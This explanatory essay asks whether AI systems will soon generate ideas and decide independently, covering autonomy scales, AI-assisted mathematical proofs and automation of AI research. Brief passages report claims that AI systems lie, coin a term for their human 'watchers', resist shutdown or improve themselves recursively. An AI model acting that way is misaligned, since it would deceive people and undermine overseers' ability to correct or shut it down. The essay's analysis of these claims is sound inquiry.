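# Will AI systems generate ideas and make decisions independently within about five years, and what would that mean for governance?

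## What is being claimed, and what would count as independent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a contract or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, people have used these systems as tools. Someone posed a problem, the program returned an answer, and someone decided what to do with it. A number of public figures, company leaders and researchers now say that within about five years AI systems will produce new ideas and make decisions without anyone directing them. Many of them add that legislatures move too slowly to respond. These two claims need separate tests because either could be true without the other. For example, law could fall behind even if AI systems still need a person to direct each step.

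Four terms recur in the debate. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. Computers run through an enormous number of examples (mostly text, for a language model) and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the outputs score better on a measure the developers chose. A prompt is the input a user gives the finished model, such as a question or an instruction. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and chooses each action in light of the previous result.

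### Harari's claim is about the present

Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens*, has argued since 2023 that AI differs in kind from every earlier invention. In *Humankind’s Comparative Advantage* (2024), an interview with the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, he calls AI the first invention in history that "can make decisions and create new ideas by itself". He points out that a nuclear weapon cannot pick its own target. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller about his book *Nexus*, he also contrasts AI with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

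Harari made a larger version of the claim at Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI is an agent, not just a tool, and compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and can also invent new kinds of knives. He added that AI systems have learned to lie and "can acquire the will to survive". His example of machine invention was "the watchers", a term AI systems had supposedly coined for the humans observing them, which he had heard about only that day.

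Harari makes nearly all of these claims in the present tense. The main exception is his claim that AI systems will "soon" be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a corporation without human executives, shareholders or trustees. He gave no date for this, and was leading up to the question of whether states should recognise AI systems as legal persons. In the same speech, he said that AI systems have neither a body nor a mind, and that there is no evidence they can feel anything. So when he says that a machine decides by itself, he does not mean that a conscious being is making the decision. His remark about a will to survive is hard to reconcile with that.

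### Schmidt's five years end in May 2029

The five-year figure comes from Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive for a decade. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with the journalist Nathan Gardels that Noema dates to 21 May 2024, Schmidt said that within five years AI would work through solutions a thousand steps long, millions of agents would operate together, and people might have to switch them off. In September 2026 news sites in several countries reported the same predictions, with the same examples, as a new warning. Mondo, in Montenegro, took the story from the *Times of India* and did not say when Schmidt had spoken. Jagran's *AI को लेकर Google के पूर्व CEO की चेतावनी*, in India, also treated the remarks as news. Infobae's *El futuro de la automatización* (2026) had already carried much the same material in January.

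His five years therefore end in May 2029, and about half of that time has passed. Counting from the September headlines would move the end to September 2031.

Mondo's wording is also more definite than that of the printed Noema interview. In Noema, Schmidt says that "some believe" agents will develop their own language, and he raises pulling the plug as a question. Mondo quotes him as saying that they will, and presents "switch it off" as his direct answer. Noema edited the conversation for clarity and brevity, so he may have been blunter when he spoke.

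Schmidt described three developments that he thought would together change the world. The first was a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) with no limit, so that a user could feed each answer back in and ask for the next step. He expected this to yield "1,000-step recipes" for problems in medicine, materials and climate in five years. The second was agents that read all of chemistry, form hypotheses, test them in a laboratory and add the results to what they know. The third was what he called "text to action", in which a person describes a piece of software and the system writes it. When asked how far off the resulting world was, he said "within five years, not 10", because of the money going into the effort and the number of groups attempting it in different ways.

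His five-year forecast was for agents that carry out very long tasks. In the interview, he gave no clear date for agents that choose their own tasks or for machines that invent independently. He said only that computers with "the capability for autonomous invention", which he pictured on army bases behind barbed wire, would exist "eventually". He also said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human help, brings threats that are coming and that nobody understands yet. He added that models which predict the next word do not amount to "high intelligence".

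Schmidt has made bolder forecasts since May 2024. In December 2024 he told ABC News, as Quartz reported, that computers would soon run "on their own, deciding what they want to do". In the same broadcast, quoted by Fortune (2024), he said that people should think seriously about unplugging a system once it can improve itself. A summary in The Singju Post (2026) of his conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, published that March, mentions a shift to autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement that could redefine human labour within the next few years. This forecast is also vaguer than the one from May 2024.

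### Three readings of one word

Harari and Schmidt use similar language for rather different things, and "independently" is where the trouble lies. It has at least three readings:

- On the weak reading, the system produces an idea or picks an action that nobody specified.
- On the middle reading, it carries out a whole project from a brief request while a person supervises.
- On the strong reading, it chooses the problem and acts with no person involved.

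Harari's sentence about decisions and ideas requires only the weak reading. If AI systems did coin "the watchers", and nobody had asked them for a name, that would be a small example of it. Schmidt's chemistry agents fit the middle reading, because a person still asks for the drug or alloy. Schmidt's later phrase about computers "deciding what they want to do" and Harari's corporation with no human executives both fit the strong reading.

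Evidence for the weak reading is not evidence for the strong one, and the weak reading describes a capability that is not new. Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes, held several competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory equipment, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself in this way. King worked on Adam, so he is not a neutral judge of its place in history, but the main results date from 2009. If "creating ideas by itself" means what Adam did, Harari was describing a capability that was already about fifteen years old when he spoke to F&D. Likewise, the fact that people still choose the problems is an argument against the strong reading, but not against Harari's sentence.

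### Two scales and one battery

Researchers have built finer measures than these three readings. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), three members of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, list more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a leading AI company, such as watching a training run for faults. They rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems do, and call the ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has since applied the scale to its own research, with the labels AL0 to AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of that work at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

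King's August 2026 paper has a scale for science in general, also numbered 0 to 5, but it isn't interchangeable with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's ratings measure how much of a given task the AI does, while King's levels measure where in the process of discovery people still have to step in.

Suppose a chemist wants a better material for the cathode, the positive electrode of a battery, and wants to avoid cobalt because it is expensive.

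| Level | The battery work on Epoch AI's scale | The battery work on King's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used. She reads the literature and picks compounds herself. | No scientific autonomy. She names a compound and has software calculate how much charge it could hold. |
| 1 | Marginal. A chatbot looks up a reference and polishes her write-up. | Task autonomy. A model ranks a list of compounds that she supplied, and she works out what the ranking means. |
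| 2 | Assists. The AI speeds up parts of the job, such as code for a simulation. She drives the work and reviews everything. | Workflow autonomy. The system searches the literature and proposes compounds and experiments. She selects among them and carries information from one stage to the next. |
| 3 | Collaborates. The AI does large chunks, such as the whole screening calculation, under close direction. She makes the calls and joins the pieces. | Closed-loop autonomy. A robotic laboratory mixes, heats and tests compounds from a fixed set of ingredients, and each result determines the next trial. She has set the target and the limits. |
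| 4 | Leads. She asks for a cobalt-free cathode, and the AI does most of the work from that request. She corrects its course and approves the result. | Research-programme autonomy. Told to improve batteries, the system settles on why cathodes crack as the thing to study, forms hypotheses and runs the experiments. She sets the budget, the ethical limits and the dates for review. |
| 5 | Autonomous. She makes the same request, and the AI does the job from end to end with little or no human involvement. | Open-ended autonomy. Nobody mentions batteries. The system judges that storing energy is an important problem, devises new concepts and ways of testing them, and pursues the programme without human intervention. |

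The weak reading doesn't match any one level in this table, because an idea that no one specified can appear at almost any level except 0. A chatbot at Epoch AI's level 1 might suggest a coating that no chemist has thought of, while a system at level 4 might run a long project in which every step is routine.

The middle reading corresponds closely to level 4 on both scales. King's level 3 is harder to place. The chemist decides in advance what the robotic laboratory is looking for and every action it can take, so it has less freedom to choose what to do than an agent working from a one-line request. Yet it may seem more independent than a supervised project, because nobody needs to approve each experiment once the laboratory starts. King's example is A-Lab, an existing laboratory that combines computer predictions, knowledge from published papers and robotics to make inorganic materials.

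The scales define level 5 differently. Epoch AI counts a system as fully autonomous if it completes a request unaided, even though a person chose the job. King's level 5 also requires the system to find the problem. Anthropic's account of AL5, as Mint relays it, is closer to King's, since the AI would identify a problem, decide how to address it, then build, test and deploy a solution. Only this stricter definition satisfies the strong reading. A future announcement that a company has "reached AL5" could be using either definition.

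King also warns against confusing autonomy with ability. He wants researchers to report the two separately, along with reliability, the range of subjects a system can handle, the importance of its findings and the risk if it fails. The level 3 robotic laboratory might discover an excellent cathode while a level 5 system spends years on worthless ones. An impressive result is therefore poor evidence of independence until someone establishes which parts of the work the system did itself. A low level also does not necessarily mean limited ability, since people may closely supervise a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons.

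### Can a machine originate anything?

Some people reject the whole ladder because they think a machine only ever does what people have told it to do. The argument goes back to Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She suggested in the same notes that it might one day compose elaborate music, though she seems to have thought that anything new in the music would come from whoever had given the orders.

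Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from what he had been taught. He answered the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone by reporting that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This is a weak kind of surprise, and he expected critics to say that it reflected his own mind and did the machine no credit. He made a stronger argument later in the paper, where he proposed building machines that learn and observed that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

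That is a fair description of a modern AI model. Nobody orders its internal steps, because nobody knows in any detail what they are, so Lovelace's remark no longer applies as she wrote it. A revised version can still be defended, because people wrote most of the text that the first large language models learned from, and developers chose the measure of success. But Turing's question about teaching applies to this version too. Anyone who thinks training prevents a machine from being original has to explain why education doesn't do the same to a physicist.

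In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when the chemist borrows a coating from dentistry to protect her cathode. Exploratory creativity works through the possibilities that an existing set of rules allows. For example, she might keep a known crystal structure and test untried proportions of iron and manganese. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not have thought before. She might find a way of storing charge that needs no crystal, which would make the old catalogue of candidates irrelevant.

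A machine could clearly do the first two, given enough computing power and some way to tell good results from bad. The argument is mostly about transformation. King discusses AM and EURISKO, programs that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s to generate their own concepts. He says the challenge they addressed, how a machine can change the language in which it represents a problem, remains unresolved. Level 5, the top of King's scale, includes creating new concepts, so it requires what Boden calls transformational creativity. The weak reading requires only a new combination of old ideas.

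Boden also distinguished between an idea that is new to whoever has it and an idea that is new in history. A model trained on a large part of the published literature can easily present an idea as its own when a forgotten paper already contains it. Someone has to search for precedents before crediting the model with an idea that is new in history.

The most direct reply to Harari is *AI is not an agent* (2025) by Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute. She quotes him telling *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and calls this an error that is becoming dominant. She argues that agents act with forethought and intention, regulate their own conduct and reflect on themselves, and that machines currently can do none of this. She also rejects describing AI as a collaborator, because that too credits the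 machine with agency. In her view, AI is an advanced tool that should stay under human control and serve human purposes. She cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs for the point that talk of machine agency hands power to the people who design and control the machines.

Margaryan's worry about power is serious, and it holds whatever machines turn out to be like, because a company can excuse itself by saying that its product "made its own decision". Her argument about agency is weaker. She asserts that machines lack the features on her list without saying how anyone would find out. Some of these features have a version that can be seen in behaviour. King describes software agents that break a goal into smaller tasks, inspect their intermediate results, spot errors and change their plans, which from the outside looks a good deal like forethought and self-regulation. If Margaryan means that no inner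 intention lies behind the behaviour, she may be right, but Harari's claim does not depend on one. He said himself at Davos, some months after her article appeared, that AI systems have no mind. The recommendation that AI should remain a tool does not show that it is one.

An AI system can be both a tool and an agent, just as a sheepdog serves the shepherd's purposes but still decides which way to run. Much of the disagreement is over the word "agent", which software engineers use for a program that picks its own next step and philosophers use for a being that acts on reasons of its own. A system can meet the engineers' definition without meeting the philosophers'.

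### What can be tested

For any work done by an AI system, an investigator can ask who chose the problem, who chose the method and who chose each action. Most of the evidence is in ordinary records. In the battery case, the prompt shows whether the chemist asked for a cobalt-free cathode or the system proposed one. The laboratory's settings show how many ingredients and procedures the system could use. The approval log shows whether the chemist authorised each experiment, and its timestamps may show whether she had time to read what she was approving.

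If the chemist's prompt contained a hint, a researcher can remove the hint, rerun the system several times and see whether it still arrives at the same material. A literature search can roughly settle whether the material was new to everyone or only to the chemist. King wants every claim by an automated scientist to carry a machine-readable record of the hypothesis, the experiments, the reasons for selecting them and the separate contributions of human and machine. Without such records, outsiders have to rely on after-the-fact reconstructions. Anthropic, for example, derived its AL4 figure from Slack messages and other internal documents, which the public cannot inspect.

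Whether a system has aims of its own is a much harder question. Researchers can test part of it by putting a system in many different situations, with different instructions, and checking whether it keeps working towards the same end even when that end conflicts with what its users asked for. A system that reliably did so would have a goal in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour. But when Harari speaks of a will to survive, he suggests something more, which behaviour alone cannot establish. A model that tries to avoid being shut down may be pursuing survival as an end, may need to stay running to finish its assigned task, or may be reproducing a pattern from the many stories in which a machine resists its makers. Careful experiments can sometimes separate these explanations. There is no agreed test for whether the system wants anything, or for what would make an aim its own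 when training produced it. Turing's point about teachers applies here too, because people did not choose their first desires either.

Boden thought that science could investigate whether computers produce things that look creative and whether they can recognise creativity, but that whether a computer could *really* be creative was a question for philosophy. All three readings of "independently", including the strong one, concern who chose what. An investigator could similarly confirm that a system had picked its own problem and acted on it alone without knowing whether it wanted anything.

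## Do AI systems already produce new ideas?

Mathematics is the easiest place to look for an answer, because mathematicians can check both whether a result is right and whether it is new. Computers can often check whether a proof holds. If specialists have listed a question as open for eighty years, an AI system that answers it probably hasn't copied the answer. During 2026, AI systems helped to settle several such questions. The results are solid, but how much of the thinking the AI systems did varied a good deal.

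### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

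In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disproved the conjecture. Its proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. Nine mathematicians checked and shortened the argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives their version, along with a personal assessment from each of them.

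The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers. These are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Adding an element of absolute value 1 to any point therefore gives another point one unit away, so getting many unit distances requires a number system with many such elements.

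Erdős worked in a single number system and got more steps by using more prime numbers. The model instead fixed the set of primes and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. The elements of each system form a lattice in a high-dimensional space. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and projects them onto a plane. As the number of dimensions increases, the number of points and the number of unit distances both grow exponentially, but the number of unit distances grows faster, and this difference in rates produces δ.

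Most of the mathematics was already known. Golod and Shafarevich had published the theorem behind these sequences of number systems in 1964, and other number theorists had used them to build codes and pack spheres. According to Alon and colleagues, the new idea was to let the number system grow without limit to place points in a plane. In Margaret Boden's terms, the idea is combinational and exploratory, because it joins two distant fields and extends a known construction.

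Erdős posed the problem, and OpenAI's staff chose to try it. OpenAI (2026) ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, without training it specifically for mathematics or building a search procedure around it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the output. No one suggested an approach, and the model produced the mathematics in one go. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation.

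Other researchers have since translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines and assumes only two results, both published earlier. Will Sawin, one of the nine, also improved the theorem by showing that δ can be 0.014. The model gave no value for δ, and the simplified proof gives a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

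### Was it a good idea or a lucky search?

The nine mathematicians disagreed about how much to conclude from this. Arul Shankar studied the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. Most of it was about building a counterexample, although nearly everyone in the field believed the conjecture was true. The model tried many approaches quickly and became methodical once it reached the one that worked. Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

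Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, was more guarded. He at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a machine might come across a counterexample by trying lots of things.

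He tried to make this intuition precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try every possible set of that length. For the unit distance problem, one hint is to look for a counterexample, and another is to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin supplied another, which was to use number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the whole list would be fairly short.

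A short hint can still be an original idea if nobody thinks of it for eighty years, and there were good reasons why nobody had. Sawin pointed out that enlarging the grid within any one number system recovers Erdős's bound, so nothing in the calculation suggests trying a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number systems of limited complexity, without success. He had also thought of letting the complexity grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a long time to explore. On this account, the model's advantages were its breadth of knowledge and its persistence with an approach that experts thought unpromising.

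Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. She added that nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. That is a significant concession, because deciding that the conjecture was worth trying to disprove was a large part of the discovery.

Her other objection is harder to answer. One success does not show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong. Daniel Litt observed that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. A system that works this way can produce a real discovery and still fail on most of the problems people give it.

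### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous problem to be resolved, the Jacobian conjecture, needed much less checking. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squashes space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

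In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Baez (2026) wrote it out. A point (x, y, z) goes to the point with these coordinates:

- y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no rule can recover the starting point from the result. Anyone can confirm the three values by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) formally verified the counterexample in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean.

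According to Ramos and his co-authors, Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. So people chose a well-known problem and the AI did much of the work of finding the map, though we can't tell from this brief credit how many suggestions Alpöge made along the way. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, analysed the map on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and thought it very unlikely that brute force alone could have found it.

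### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line, which would mean that the primes are spread as evenly as they can be.

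This time a person was involved throughout. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that solving the problem had been Alpöge's stated ambition since he left Harvard in 2014. He and Claude worked on it from 6 October to 16 November, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* (2026). He set the direction and Claude did a large part of the technical work.

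*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own, more specific account. The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem and found the right larger setting in which to do the same. This led him and Claude to consider a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then suggested using √X links to study the primes up to a number X. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

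He also admits that he has not mastered all of it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warned in a footnote that his description of Claude's parts, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The machine-generated draft in ordinary mathematical prose is more than 250,000 pages long.

Nobody could check that by reading it, so Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. CzechCrunch mentions that reviewers had recently found problems of this kind, such as non-standard assumptions, in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof a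 day after the release. They used several separate checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The Riemann proof is a far greater achievement than the unit distance disproof, but it is weaker evidence of independence. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied hints, which may have been long and which few other people could have given, but they were not enough for him to finish alone. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he did not think any human had been close to finding this argument. A human proof of another kind may still appear. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 900-page draft that Alessandro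 Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which mathematicians are still working through.

Some mathematicians doubt that the proof has given them any ideas yet. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", and comparing the work to strip-mining. This complaint about understanding may fade, as Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. But a person who proves a theorem can usually explain why it is true, and this result came without anyone who could do that.

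A smaller result from August bears more directly on independence, because nobody had asked for it. Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a bound from 41.6% to 67.2% in a closely related question about the zeros of the zeta function, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic calls this an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude volunteered to write the finding up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

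### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s. It involves two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are almost identical, except that the determinant has minus signs in front of half its terms. These signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

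The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Each comes with a version in Lean, so it can be checked in the same way as Riemann. Two rival companies had AI-written proofs within a day of each other, which suggests that the ability does not depend on one gifted collaborator. This doesn't establish who thought of the approach in either case, because an AI system can write a proof by following a person's plan, as Claude partly did with Riemann.

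### When experts judge the ideas

Most fields have nothing like Lean. A proposed experiment may look clever and then fail, and the only quick test is to ask specialists for their opinion. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this on a large scale in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one research proposal each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, wrote proposals on the same seven topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that the prose would not reveal the author, and 79 specialists then scored them blind.

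The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human proposals averaged 4.84. The AI proposals also scored higher for excitement and slightly lower for feasibility, although the feasibility difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence has limits. The human contributors did not submit their best work. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of ideas they had ever had. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. An idea that seems novel on paper also has little value if it doesn't work.

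Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested that last worry in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned proposals from the first study to 43 researchers, who each spent about a hundred hours carrying one out and wrote a four-page paper on the result. Specialists again reviewed the work without knowing whether the idea came from a person or an AI. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their original advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. With 43 projects, this reversal is only weak evidence that the human ideas were better, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings is stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated them when they could see only the plan.

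A likely reason for this is that language models are very good at producing text with the features of an original proposal, such as an unusual pairing of methods, whether or not the pairing makes sense. Researchers find out whether it does when they carry out the project. In mathematics they find out at once, because a bad idea yields no proof.

These studies tested a model from 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. AI systems also seem to be getting better at telling good ideas from merely new ones, which was the weak point. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems now sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Predicting success is a different skill from generating ideas, but a system with both can discard its own bad proposals before anyone spends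 a hundred hours on them.

### From an idea to a finished paper or protein

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, tried to automate the whole research process. Its system, the AI Scientist, proposes a hypothesis in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, draws the graphs and writes the paper. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the company submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned.

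Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, and that seems about right. The workshop invited papers on methods that had not worked as well as hoped, and the accepted paper reported that a way of training neural networks did not help. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the conferences that host them. People set the broad theme and chose which three of the generated papers to submit. But no one supplied the hypothesis or edited the text, so the system carried out a modest project from start to finish.

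Biology is a harder test because a molecule has to work outside the computer. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI described using its general-purpose models to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, which is how many drugs act. Researchers usually use specialised models trained on biological data for this, but GPT-6.2 worked out its designs through reasoning and code. In the laboratory, proteins based on these designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, and about 11% of the designs worked.

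An 11% success rate is useful in a laboratory, where a team can make many candidates and keep the few that bind, though it would be far too low for a proof. The AI system also had more help than in the unit distance case. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and to choose among the candidates. The task specified the targets, so the novelty was in the molecules.

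### Why the ideas resemble one another

A single original answer is little evidence of the range of answers a system can give. While preparing their 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had their system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates.

Jiang and colleagues studied the same tendency across many models in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as for a story or a slogan. For each of 100 of these, they took 50 responses from each model, using settings that increase random variation. To measure how alike two responses were, they converted each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value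 near 0 means the texts have little in common.

Responses from the same model were very similar, with an average similarity between pairs above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Different companies' models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

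Embeddings can exaggerate how alike two answers are, because answers to the same question share a subject whatever else they say. A shared subject does not so easily explain the river and the weaver. Models probably converge because companies train them on much the same text and then reward the kind of answer that people tend to prefer, which pushes each model towards a few safe answers. Human writers repeat themselves too, but they have lived different lives, whereas copies of a model share the same training.

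None of this conflicts with the results in mathematics, because an idea is original if it differs from what people already knew, even if the model gives it repeatedly. A model could propose the same unusual construction every time someone asks about unit distances, and the construction would still have been new to mathematics. One correct answer was enough there, and a proof checker can reject any number of failures. Repetition is a danger in work that needs variety. If most of a field's researchers ask the same few models what to study next, each may receive a suggestion that is new to them, but the field as a whole may explore less.

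### Which kind of independence this is

AI systems already generate ideas independently in the weak sense of producing ideas that nobody specified, as the unit distance construction shows.

Some work fits the middle reading, in which a system completes a whole project from a brief request. The unit distance disproof fits because the model received a problem and returned a complete argument, which people then checked. The AI Scientist's paper also fits, though its quality was much lower. The Riemann proof doesn't quite fit, because Alpöge guided much of the work. In the protein work, other specialised systems did part of the job.

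None of these cases supports the strong reading, in which the system also picks the problem and acts with nobody involved. OpenAI wrote of the unit distance result that "people choose the problems that matter". King lists recognising which questions are important, rather than merely solvable, among the things human scientists still do better. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions soon, and he may be right. So far, though, the closest any of these systems has come to finding its own question is the August theorem, and that work began when somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis.

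## How much do AI systems already decide without a person?

AI companies' own research is the best-measured example of AI systems making decisions at work. Anthropic and OpenAI record what their agents do, and both published figures from these records in September 2026. This research is also unusually important because an AI system that could do all of it alone could design its own successor.

### Anthropic's automation index

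Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports an automation index with 26% of the company's research work at AL4, where the AI leads and a person supervises. To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them into a tree of broad areas of work that divide into narrower ones, and had Claude rate them on Epoch AI's scale.

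That August figure was up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so about two-thirds was at AL3, under a person's close direction. In August, then, a person usually still made the main decisions while Claude did much of the labour.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in 2026, describes a job that looks like AL4. A routine software upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. Once the engineer had decided that the crash needed fixing,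 Claude made nearly all the decisions about how to find the cause.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how much the systems improved. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when people stop directing it closely, and a modest improvement in reliability could lead them to do that for many tasks at once.

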